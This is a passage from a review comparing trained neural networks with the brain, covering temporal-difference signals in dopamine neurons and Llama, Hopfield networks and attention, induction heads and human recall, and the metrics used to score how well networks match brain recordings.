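Both systems share building blocks by design, and their tuning also matches, but their algorithms differ. In sparse coding, once one pattern accounts for an edge, the amounts of similar patterns fall, because using them too would add activity without improving the reconstruction. A standard convolutional layer has no such competition, and each unit computes its own weighted sum and rectifies it. The filters are also weak evidence about the purpose of the visual cortex, since both reconstructing and labelling photographs can produce them. A first-layer unit can only add up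 pixels, and edges may be useful for almost any task involving photographs.

A match on a feature further from the pixels would be more informative, and high-low frequency detectors are a candidate. Schubert, Voss and colleagues described these units in an image-classification network in 2021. Each unit responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine texture and the other is smooth or coarse, as often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. In *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2023), Ding and colleagues reported cells whose receptive fields also divide into two parts, and the division tends to fall on boundaries between regions of different spatial frequency. The match is only partial, because one part of the mouse cell's receptive field prefers a fixed pattern while the other responds to a texture even if it shifts, which is not part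 of how Schubert and colleagues defined their units. Schubert and colleagues also traced the connections that produce the response in the network, whereas the evidence from the mouse covers only the responses.

### The reward that fails to arrive

Research on reward started from an equation for learning, and the match is with one of its terms. An animal that learns to expect rewards needs some estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Call this estimate the value $V$ of the current situation. Temporal-difference learning improves it by comparing successive estimates:

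$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here $r$ is the reward received on the way to the next situation, and $\gamma$, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. The error $\delta$ is positive if the outcome is better than expected and negative if it is worse. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $V(\text{now})$.

Suppose that a light comes on, a short wait follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the fraction one half, and let all values start at zero. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. On the first trial the only surprise is the juice, with $\delta = 1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, which raises the value of waiting to 0.5. On the second trial the step from the light to the wait already brings an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$. Over further trials the error moves back to the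 light:

| Value of δ when | Light comes on | Wait begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second trial | 0 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| Third trial | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| After many trials | +0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice omitted | +0.81 | 0 | −1 |

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. The neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice had little effect. When the juice did not arrive, firing dropped below its usual level at about the time the juice was due.

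The drop is the most informative of these results because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. A cell that responded only to pleasant things, or to signs of them, would not change its firing. The drop requires a prediction of when the reward will arrive. The evidence is therefore stronger than a resemblance in tuning, because $\delta$ is a quantity in a specific algorithm and the neurons follow it through several conditions in which it behaves differently. Whittington and Dorrell cite dopamine as a case where the responses of single neurons helped researchers work out which algorithm the brain uses. The recordings alone do not show where the brain stores $V$ or how it computes the difference. Dopamine also has other roles, and Whittington and Dorrell mention that it tags memories at synapses and so influences which of them the brain later replays.

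### A similar error inside a language model

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, but they can also learn simple tasks from examples in their input without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses something like $\delta$ when the task is to earn rewards.

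In the main task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again to receive a reward. The first choice never earned a reward itself, so a learner that considered only immediate rewards had no basis for making it. Llama played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven episodes to help it explore. It earned clearly more reward than expected by chance, while the version with 8 billion parameters performed at about chance level.

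Demircan and colleagues then fitted several simple learners to Llama's choices. The best was Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that keeps a value $Q$ for every action in every state and uses the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_a Q(\text{next}, a) - Q(\text{now}, \text{action taken})$$

Q-learning scored 2,729, where lower is better, and a learner that ignored future rewards scored 2,864. A learner that only repeated its earlier choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

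To look for the error inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of Llama's 80 blocks, which represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. The autoencoder's objective is close to Olshausen and Field's, but applied to network activity instead of image patches. The feature that correlated best with $\delta$, at 0.58, was in block 34. Its activity also jumped when the rewards or the effects of the choices changed without warning partway through a run.

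The researchers then replaced the activity in block 34 before each choice with the autoencoder's reconstruction, setting this feature to zero. Llama earned less, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least related to $\delta$ involved the same replacement but did not make the choices look less like Q-learning, so the replacement itself did not cause that change. Holding the original feature at −10 weakened the correlations with $\delta$ and $Q$ in later blocks.

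Two more tasks extended the result. In one, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were better when the prompt included the true rewards rather than random ones, so it was not just memorising sequences of moves. When the researchers switched off four features whose correlation with $\delta$ was at least 0.75, the predictions became clearly worse.

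The other task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named nodes in three clusters and predicted the next node. Temporal-difference learning still works here if visits to nodes replace rewards. It then learns how often the walk is likely to reach each node in the near future. This is the successor representation, which neuroscientists also use as a model of the hippocampus. Llama's features matched the error signal from this kind of learning better (a correlation of 0.60) than the surprise of a learner that only counts transitions (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. That is a substantial loss, because each node has about four neighbours and even perfect knowledge of the network would give roughly 25%.

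The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained, and it is the highest among a large number of features in 80 blocks. But the interventions don't settle whether Llama runs the temporal-difference update. The prompt contains the whole history of choices and rewards, so the model could instead recompute the values from it at each step. A model that did this might still contain a signal for surprising outcomes, and removing that signal might still impair its choices. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which circuits produce the signal. In the task without rewards, when they removed a feature that tracked the error, features that tracked it also reappeared soon afterwards in later blocks.

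Llama and the dopamine system therefore seem to share a variable of the algorithm, but Llama has not been shown to use the rest of it. Even if it does, the implementation must differ, because in the standard account dopamine changes the strength of synapses, whereas Llama's weights stay fixed while it plays. Whatever Llama learns about the rewards during play must be in its activations.

### Recalling by similarity

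For memory, the resemblance begins with the formulas. A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, stores patterns in the weights between its neurons. To store a pattern $p$ (written as a row of numbers), it adds the product of every two entries to the weight between the corresponding neurons. After many patterns, the weights are $M = \sum_\tau p_\tau^{\top} p_\tau$. If a cue $q$, perhaps a damaged copy of one pattern, now sets the activity, one pass through the weights gives

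$$qM = \sum_\tau (q \cdot p_\tau)\, p_\tau$$

The cue reactivates each stored pattern in proportion to how similar the two are. The network then applies a nonlinear function and repeats the process until its activity settles, ideally at the complete memory, which is an attractor. Recall fails abruptly when the network stores too many memories. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put the limit for perfect recall at roughly $N$ patterns in a network of $N$ neurons.

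The sum above blends similar memories. If the cue's similarities to three memories are 3, 2 and 0, it mixes the first two in a ratio of 60 to 40. Modern Hopfield networks reduce this blending by passing the similarities through a softmax, which multiplies each similarity by a number $\beta$, raises the constant $e$ to that power, and divides each result by the total so that the weights add up to 1. With $\beta = 4$, the same three memories get weights of about 98%, 2% and almost nothing.

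Attention, the central operation of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models), compares a query $q$ with a set of keys and returns a weighted sum of the corresponding values. Next to each other, the two rules are

$$\underbrace{q \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta\, qP^{\top}\big)\,P}_{\text{modern Hopfield update}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,V}_{\text{attention}}$$

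The rows of $P$ are the stored patterns, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, and $d$ is the dimension of a key. The two rules are equal if $K = V = P$, $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$, and the Hopfield network takes a single step. Ramsauer and colleagues pointed out the connection in 2020 in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*.

Trained transformers usually depart from these conditions. They compute keys and values with different weights, so attention can match one thing and return another, such as the word that came after the matching word. They also apply each attention layer once instead of repeating it until the activity settles. So attention is a general form of one step of recall, and the equation connects transformers to brains only if some brain area works like a Hopfield network.

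### A transformer that learns a map

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) modelled the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex as two cooperating parts in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*. One part tracks location by path integration, and the other is a Hopfield-like memory that links each location to what the animal perceives there. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) showed that this model is closely related to a transformer in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*.

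Both must predict what a walker will see next. If the walker sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west, it should expect the cat, even though it has never gone west from the pig. This requires a rule about space that holds in every environment.

The original model stores each location $g_\tau$ multiplied by the observation $x_\tau$ made there. When it queries the memory with its current location $g_t$, the equation for Hopfield recall simplifies, apart from weightings that are probably about constant, to

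$$\sum_\tau (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau$$

This is attention without the softmax, where locations serve as both queries and keys, and observations serve as values. The animal's location corresponds to a transformer's position encoding, the set of numbers that marks each token's place in a text.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens built a transformer on this plan. They computed queries and keys from position alone and values from observations alone. They replaced the usual fixed position encodings with ones that the network updates after each movement, using learned weights specific to that movement. After training, some units in the position encoding resembled grid cells, and others had band-like tuning. The transformer learned from far fewer examples than the older model, but the researchers did not claim that the comparison was fair, because they had not optimised the older model's code.

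Their proposal also gives a new account of place cells. If one group of neurons carries the query and another has one neuron for each stored memory, the softmax silences most of the memory neurons at any moment. Each memory neuron therefore fires only near the place where the network formed its memory. In a new environment, the neurons fire in unrelated places. Real place cells often change where they fire too, but not quite at random, as they tend to move to places that fit the firing of grid cells. To account for this, Whittington, Warren and Behrens suggest that other cells in the hippocampus keep a fixed relationship to the grid cells.

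The three researchers base the comparison with the brain on the mathematical relationship between the two models, not on the similar cells. This is sensible, because they designed their transformer to fit the theory of the hippocampus. Their transformer is much less like the networks that produce text. The researchers also note that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech. If transformers do describe how the brain handles language, they must therefore describe other areas.

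### What comes after a repeated word

Ordinary language models have induction heads, which are attention heads (parallel units of attention) that look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the text contains "cat table" and "cat" appears again, an induction head finds the first "cat" and makes "table" more likely as the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability consider these heads important for in-context learning.

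People do something comparable in free recall, where they hear a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to continue with a neighbour from the list (contiguity), and more often with a later neighbour than with an earlier one (forward asymmetry). The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, CMR for short, explains this by a slowly changing context:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}$$

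The context $t_i$ after word $i$ is the previous context scaled by $\rho$, plus the new word's contribution scaled by $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.7$ and the words are unrelated, $\rho$ must be about 0.71 to keep the context at constant length. After the fifth word, the context contains that word at strength 0.7, the fourth at 0.5 and the third at 0.36.

The model links each word to the context just before it. Cueing with the fifth word therefore activates the sixth with strength 0.7, the seventh with 0.5 and the eighth with 0.36. Recalling a word can also bring back the context in which it appeared. That context resembles the contexts of the preceding words too, so earlier neighbours also become more likely to be recalled. With $\beta = 1$ the context holds only the latest word, and recall follows the exact order of the list.

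In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) showed that CMR can be written as a two-layer transformer with one kind of induction head. The first layer retrieves the context in which the current word appeared earlier, and the second retrieves the word that belongs to that context. This correspondence uses attention without a softmax and maps CMR's context, which changes step by step, onto position encodings that transformers normally process in parallel.

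Ji-An and colleagues next fitted CMR to attention heads in 12 language models. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured each head's average attention score at different distances from the earlier copy of the current token. For the top induction heads, CMR's average error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ were within the range found in human experiments. Removing the tenth of heads that CMR fitted best impaired most models' use of earlier text more than removing the same number of random heads did. The researchers add that this does not prove that the CMR-like pattern is responsible, because those heads might contribute in some other way.

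The models' output looks less like human recall. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models a list of 500 random words, followed by a cue that repeated a word from the middle of the list. They averaged the predictions over 5,000 orderings of the list to remove the effect of word meaning. In people, the likelihood of recall falls off gradually on both sides of the cue's place in the list. In most of the models, the likelihood peaked sharply at the word right after that place and was almost flat elsewhere. Llama barely showed the peak, and the version of Mistral without instruction training tended to repeat the cue.

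These findings are compatible if the gradual falloff exists in the heads but not in the output. Ji-An and colleagues used attention scores from before the softmax, which turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. The models would then resemble CMR with $\beta$ close to 1, which recalls a list in order.

Induction heads do contribute to this recitation. Bajaj and colleagues showed two of the model families several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then had them copy a new list. Instruction-trained Llama moved on to the correct next letter with probability 0.98. This fell to 0.28 when they removed 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 when they removed 50 other heads. Language models and people thus both retrieve items through their neighbours in a sequence, so their algorithms are similar at a coarse level. But the models largely don't show the finer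 pattern of errors and backward jumps that CMR was meant to explain.

### Slots or a map

Attention and Hopfield networks both keep memories outside the ongoing activity of the network that uses them. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can instead hold a short sequence in its activity alone. Recordings show that it uses "slots", separate groups of activity patterns that each hold one item of the sequence.

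Suppose a loop of three places has item A at the first, B at the second and C at the third. A network with slots can hold the items "here", "one step ahead" and "two steps ahead" in different parts of its activity. At the first place the slots contain A, B and C, and a step forward shifts the contents to B, C and A. A network with an external memory can instead keep only its position active, update it by path integration, and look up the item stored with that position. With ten possible items and one cell for each alternative, the slots need 30 cells, while the network with an external memory needs three for position and ten for the item, not counting the memory itself.

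In *A tale of two algorithms*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025) developed a theory connecting the two methods and compared them in neural networks. Recurrent networks trained on sequence memory tasks learned slots like those in the prefrontal cortex. With an external memory, such as a Hopfield network, they learned to path-integrate like the hippocampal system. The task was the same, so the difference in algorithm came from the architecture. Architecture may also explain why the two brain areas solve similar problems in different ways. The hippocampus can store new associations quickly in its synapses, whereas the slots work without synaptic changes.

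Architecture may not fully explain the resemblance. *A Minimal Task Reveals Emergent Path Integration* (2026) describes a recurrent network that learned to predict the next item in unfamiliar scenes. Its activity contained a running estimate of position and temporary links between items and positions.

Even plain recurrent networks trained on the same task can develop different solutions. In *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, standard training on one sequence-memory task produced two kinds of network. Some stored the items in fixed slots, as in the prefrontal cortex, and others stored them in activity patterns that changed over time. The networks with fixed slots could use them for sequences of new lengths, while the others generalised differently, so testing with longer or shorter sequences can help distinguish the two kinds.

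## How well trained networks predict brain recordings

Researchers have noticed grid cells, edge detectors and reward signals in individual units of trained networks. They also compare whole layers with whole brain areas and express the resemblance as a single score. Because they can easily compute this score for hundreds of networks, it has become the usual evidence that training on a task makes a network brain-like, although the score is hard to interpret.

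### From images to a score

Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a series of visual areas that supports object recognition. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

The commonest score is linear predictivity. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network, then look for a weighted sum of the units in one layer that reproduces the response of a recorded neuron. If $y_i$ is the neuron's response to image $i$ and $x_i$ is the layer's activity, ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

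$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The sum covers only the images used for fitting. The second term penalizes large weights, which is important because a layer often produces more numbers than there are stimuli. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) described each video clip by 5,919 numbers and had 1,000 clips for fitting. With so many more numbers than clips, some weighted sum will usually fit every response exactly, including the noise. The penalty limits this, and the score is computed only on stimuli left out of the fit. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used responses to 2,560 images, recorded from 168 electrodes in monkeys' IT. They fitted a linear regression on 90% of the images, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

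Even a perfect model could not predict a neuron's responses exactly, because the same image evokes a slightly different response each time. If noise makes up half the variance in the responses, no model can explain more than the other half. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and researchers estimate it by showing the same images repeatedly. When scores are divided by the ceiling, a network that explains 30% of the variance with a ceiling of 50% scores 60%.

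Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Gokce and Schrimpf use correlations, while Höfling and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained. A correlation of 0.7 means that only 49% of the variance is explained.

### Comparing distances between images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the network and the brain without fitting any weights. In each system, it measures how different the activity patterns are for every pair of images, commonly as one minus their correlation. This gives one table of distances for the brain and one for the network, and the score is the correlation between the two tables.

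Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is similar but uses products of patterns instead of distances. Let $X$ hold the network's activity, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let $Y$ hold the brain's activity in the same form. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The score is 1 if the two tables of products are the same up to scale.

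These measures treat repeated units differently from linear predictivity. Suppose a brain area has just two neurons, with these activities relative to their averages:

| Neuron | Large cat | Small cat | Large cup | Small cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cats | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Prefers large things | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A network with the same two units matches the brain on every measure. If the network also has a second copy of the cat unit, a weighted sum can give that copy zero weight and still reproduce both neurons exactly, but the distances change. In the brain, the large cat is at a squared distance of 4 from both the large cup and the small cat. In the network, its squared distance from the large cup is 8, because two units now respond differently to cats and cups.

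| Network | Linear predictivity | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same units as the brain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of the cat unit | 1 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Ten copies of the cat unit | 1 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The RSA values use squared distances, since correlations are uninformative with only two neurons, and the linear fit assumes a negligible penalty.

Whether the copies should count depends on the question being asked. Yamins and Nayebi consider them irrelevant to the task. They also point out that electrodes sample a brain area unevenly, which can have the same effect as extra copies. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues (2025) prefer predictive maps because a good mechanistic model of the brain should predict firing rates.

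But how much of an area's activity reflects each property may be a fact about the brain, and a linear map hides it. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs and colleagues (2021) found that fitting the networks to the brain data improved the match with human IT by 124%. They concluded that training supplies useful features but doesn't readily produce them in the same proportions as the brain.

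### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure affects which networks look brain-like. Soni and colleagues (2024) scored a collection of models in several ways. Yamins and Nayebi report that the scores correlated at 0.73 for linear predictivity and RSA, 0.67 for linear predictivity and CKA, and 0.64 for RSA and CKA. Even the most correlated pair shares only about half its variance. The lowest correlation is surprising, because The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* gives RSA and CKA as an example of measures that can be essentially identical. Details such as whether to subtract averages first evidently affect the scores.

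Yamins and Nayebi suggest two causes for the imperfect correlations. The networks may differ in irrelevant ways, such as the number of copies of a unit, or the electrodes may have sampled the brain unevenly. Only the first would be a real difference between the networks, and nobody yet knows how much each cause contributes.

The problem also arises outside vision. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos et al., 2024) compared task-trained recurrent networks with two sets of recordings from monkeys. The choice of similarity measure affected which networks came out closer to the data, and even whether the networks came out closer than altered versions of the recordings themselves. The paper also found that what counts as a good score varies with the measure and the dataset.

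One could choose between measures by asking which best tracks behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo et al., 2024) compared eight measures this way. CKA and another measure of overall geometry tracked behaviour well and clearly separated trained from untrained networks, while linear predictivity tracked behaviour only moderately. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the comparison included many poorly performing networks with random filters. They expect linear predictivity to track behaviour better among networks that all do the task well, but they have not tested this.

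RSA and CKA also have weaknesses. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA becomes unreliable when units far outnumber images. This happens because in a space of very many dimensions, the patterns for any two images are nearly at right angles even if the activity is pure noise, so two unrelated systems produce similar tables.

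RSA can mislead when properties of the images are correlated. If all the animals in an image set were round and all the tools were long, a system that sorted by shape could produce nearly the same distances between images as one that recognised animals. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic et al., 2024) showed with simulations that systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways can easily get high RSA scores when the image set contains confounds like this.

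### From a steady rise to a plateau

The hopes for these scores go back to *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), in which Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared networks with recordings from monkeys' V4 and IT. The better a network was at categorising objects, the better it predicted IT. The top layer of their best network explained about half of the explainable variance in IT, and an intermediate layer predicted V4 well. The result was striking because they had used the recordings only to fit the final linear map. It suggested that researchers could easily improve brain models by building better image classifiers.

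That route now seems to lead less far. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training images. They tested them against monkey recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and against primates' behaviour when recognising objects. Across these networks, they fitted the following curves for the score $S$:

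$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The neural score levels off at 0.48, less than half of the possible maximum. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 31% of the remaining gap to that level. The behavioural curve continues towards 1, but slowly: halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. A perfect match with behaviour is therefore a very long extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

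More training data raised the scores more than more parameters did, and scores rose more for IT than for V1. The content of the data mattered too, since training on handwritten digits hardly changed the scores. Networks trained without labels reached the same plateau, so labels probably don't cause it.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used three benchmarks of primate perception and neural responses. They found that networks' alignment with primates is levelling off, and in some cases worsening, as the networks reach human or superhuman accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate networks may use different visual strategies from primates. If so, making classifiers more accurate could make them worse models of the brain.

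In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained vision models with fMRI brain scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen, from people looking at photographs. Models that performed better on ImageNet also predicted the scans better. In some higher visual areas, the median model reached about 60% of the noise ceiling. This doesn't rule out a plateau among the best models, because the correlation is across a wide range of models. The recordings also differ, as each point in an fMRI image averages over a great many neurons.

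A single overall score can hide the plateau. Brain-Score, the public benchmark that supplied Gokce and Schrimpf's tests, averages neural and behavioural results. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert et al., 2024) reports that behaviour explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score at the time, while neural predictivity explained 33.33%. A network could therefore rise in the ranking mainly by matching primate behaviour more closely.

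### Sentence length and other shortcuts in language

Similarly, early language research compared many models and found that those that did better on language tasks also better predicted activity in the brain's language areas. Controls have since weakened this evidence considerably.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed three datasets from an influential comparison, concentrating on fMRI scans of people reading short passages. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so consecutive sentences evoke similar responses whatever they mean. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random. If the fourth and sixth sentences of a passage are in the fitting set, a model can predict the response to the fifth just from its place in the passage. With random splits, a feature that encoded only closeness in time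 predicted the responses better than the language models did, and it accounted for most of what they had explained.

The group then kept neighbouring sentences together. Untrained language models still scored above chance on the passage data, but sentence length and position in the passage accounted for all of that score. For trained models, these two properties and fixed word meanings accounted for most of the score, and context and sentence structure added a little more. A simple list of word meanings would therefore have scored similarly to a network that builds up the meaning of a sentence.

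*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training. Their alignment with the brain's language areas tracked their knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning. The link between predicting the next word and matching the brain weakened once models passed human proficiency, much as the link between accuracy and matching the brain did in vision models. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better when the comparison controlled for the number of features available to the linear map.

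### Flexible maps, many dimensions and untrained networks

Sceptics have proposed several explanations for high scores that don't require the network to work like the brain. The simplest is that the linear map is too flexible. Testing on new images ensures that a score doesn't merely reflect memorised noise, but very different networks can still supply enough useful features for the map to predict the recordings well. Höfling and colleagues tested 47 vision models on fMRI from ten people who watched short videos. The best included a model trained to match images with captions, one trained to recover three-dimensional structure, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels. In most brain areas, several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the best score.

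The flexibility of regression cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that the dimensions of network activity shared by many networks were also the ones that most resembled human brain activity. This held in every layer and every person, and it still held when they replaced regression with a one-to-one matching that allowed no reweighting. Their simulations showed that the method would have detected a mismatch between how widely a dimension was shared and how closely it resembled brain activity.

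A related explanation is that a high-dimensional representation gives the linear map more dimensions to use in fitting the recordings. AlKhamissi and colleagues' result on the number of features shows that this can affect comparisons. Yu and colleagues still found large differences between vision models after reducing each one to 300 dimensions before the regression, which removes much of a wide network's advantage.

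They also estimated each representation's dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance on a line and quadruples it on a surface, so the rate of growth indicates the dimension. Models with a lower dimension by this local measure predicted brain recordings better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more dimensions always help, although the relationship was much weaker when dimension was measured over larger neighbourhoods.

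The high scores of untrained networks are harder to dismiss. Gokce and Schrimpf found that fully convolutional networks already had high neural scores with random weights. The trained networks that Storrs and colleagues tested explained 57% more of the explainable variance in human IT than untrained ones, so the untrained ones explained nearly two thirds as much. Yamins and Nayebi respond that an untrained network of a successful design is far from a random function. They are right, because a convolutional network has local filters and pooling whatever its weights. But it inherited these features from models of the visual system, so their contribution to the score is little evidence of what training does. The improvement over an untrained network of the same design measures the effect of training, but many published scores do not separate it out.

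### Layers in anatomical order

A better defense of the scores is that early layers of vision networks tend to predict early visual areas best, middle layers intermediate areas, and late layers IT. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this ordering rules out the deflationary explanations, including high dimensionality. If a layer did well only because it offered many features, there would be no reason to expect its best match at the corresponding stage of the brain. They describe the pattern as fairly general but not universal, and cite language as a possible exception.

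The shared order of network layers and visual areas counts against the crudest form of the flexibility objection, but it is weaker evidence that training finds the brain's algorithm. Units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image and combine more nonlinear steps, and the same is true of later visual areas. Some of the order could therefore come from stacking layers, even without training. Measuring training's contribution would require comparing the order in trained and untrained networks of the same design.

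Höfling and colleagues devised a stricter test. They used activity in each visual area of one person's brain to predict every visual area in another person's, which gave each area a characteristic profile of scores. Suppose that one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 with a score of 0.8, V2 with 0.7 and a late area with 0.3. A network layer that scores 0.8 on all three predicts V1 as well as another person's V1 does, but it has the wrong profile because it also contains information that V1 lacks.

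The profiles were stable from person to person, and for early areas they resembled the pattern of physical connections between brain regions. No model matched the profiles as well as another brain did, and the models with the highest ordinary scores often matched them poorly. The V-JEPA models had some of the highest ordinary scores, but when measured by linear predictivity, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. The profile test excluded them for most areas.

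Höfling and colleagues found that, measured by linear predictivity, the best models predicted most brain areas at least as well as one person's brain predicted another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather et al., 2025) proposes judging models against such comparisons between brains. However, a single person's scan is a noisy predictor, whereas a network's activity contains no measurement noise. A network can therefore predict a person's brain responses better than another person's scan does without being more brain-like. When Höfling and colleagues averaged the other nine people's scans before making the comparison, the standard rose substantially. They conclude that a network may be a useful tool for predicting responses without being a model of how the brain computes them. This distinction applies even more to networks fitted directly to neural data.

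### One reality or many environments

Networks with different designs and tasks may resemble each other and the brain because they are all learning the same thing. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that brains and machines both have to extract the underlying structure of the world from images, sounds and text. As systems gain data and capacity, their representations should therefore converge on a shared model of reality, even if one system learns from pictures and another from words. Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions are consistent with this hypothesis, as are Yu and colleagues' results, in which the models that performed better also resembled each other more.

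*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) explains the same findings differently. *Umwelt* is the biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's umwelt includes ultraviolet light, which guides it to flowers, but not red light. On this view, a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and possible actions, so two systems resemble each other to the extent that these constraints overlap. The constraints on networks and human brains overlap a great deal because people built the networks. The networks learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, they often sort objects into categories that people named, and many of their designs borrow from human vision.

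The two hypotheses offer different explanations for the differences that remain. If there is a single best representation, departures from it should be errors that vary from system to system. Bosch and colleagues instead point to systematic differences. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do. This shared departure looks more like an effect of shared training conditions than random error.

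This evidence is inconclusive. The Platonic hypothesis concerns systems with enough data and capacity, and its supporters can say that today's networks, and certainly bees, fall short of that. Even the falling scores that Linsley and colleagues report are compatible with the hypothesis if the human brain is some way from the best representation, because a network could then become more similar to the brain at first and less similar as it improved further. Bosch and colleagues allow that some basic features, such as the presence of solid obstacles, may be common to all animals.

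A better test would use networks that have less in common with people. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks on data that is less human, with other designs and goals, and measuring where the resemblance stops. For instance, researchers could train a series of networks on the light a bee's eyes receive and the tasks a bee performs, with more data and capacity each time. If the larger networks became steadily more like human-centred networks of similar ability, that would support the Platonic hypothesis. If they became very good at the bee's tasks but stayed in a separate cluster, and matched recordings from bees better than recordings from people, the Umwelt hypothesis would explain the results better. Bosch and colleagues expect the second outcome, since in their view more brain capacity and data would not give a bee human representations. The test would also need a measure that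 can separate the clusters, because linear predictivity alone might well score them equally.

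## Whether hard tasks leave only one kind of solution

If a task had only one good solution, every system that learned the task would end up with it, which would largely explain why brains and trained networks resemble each other. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that hard tasks come close to having only one good solution. Under their contravariance principle, the harder the task, the fewer and more alike the networks that solve it.

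The idea is similar to counting equations and unknowns. A formula with three adjustable numbers can usually meet one requirement in endlessly many ways, but three independent requirements leave few options. The comparison also shows why the principle applies only to networks of a fixed size. A larger network has more adjustable numbers, so it may again have many ways to meet the same requirements.

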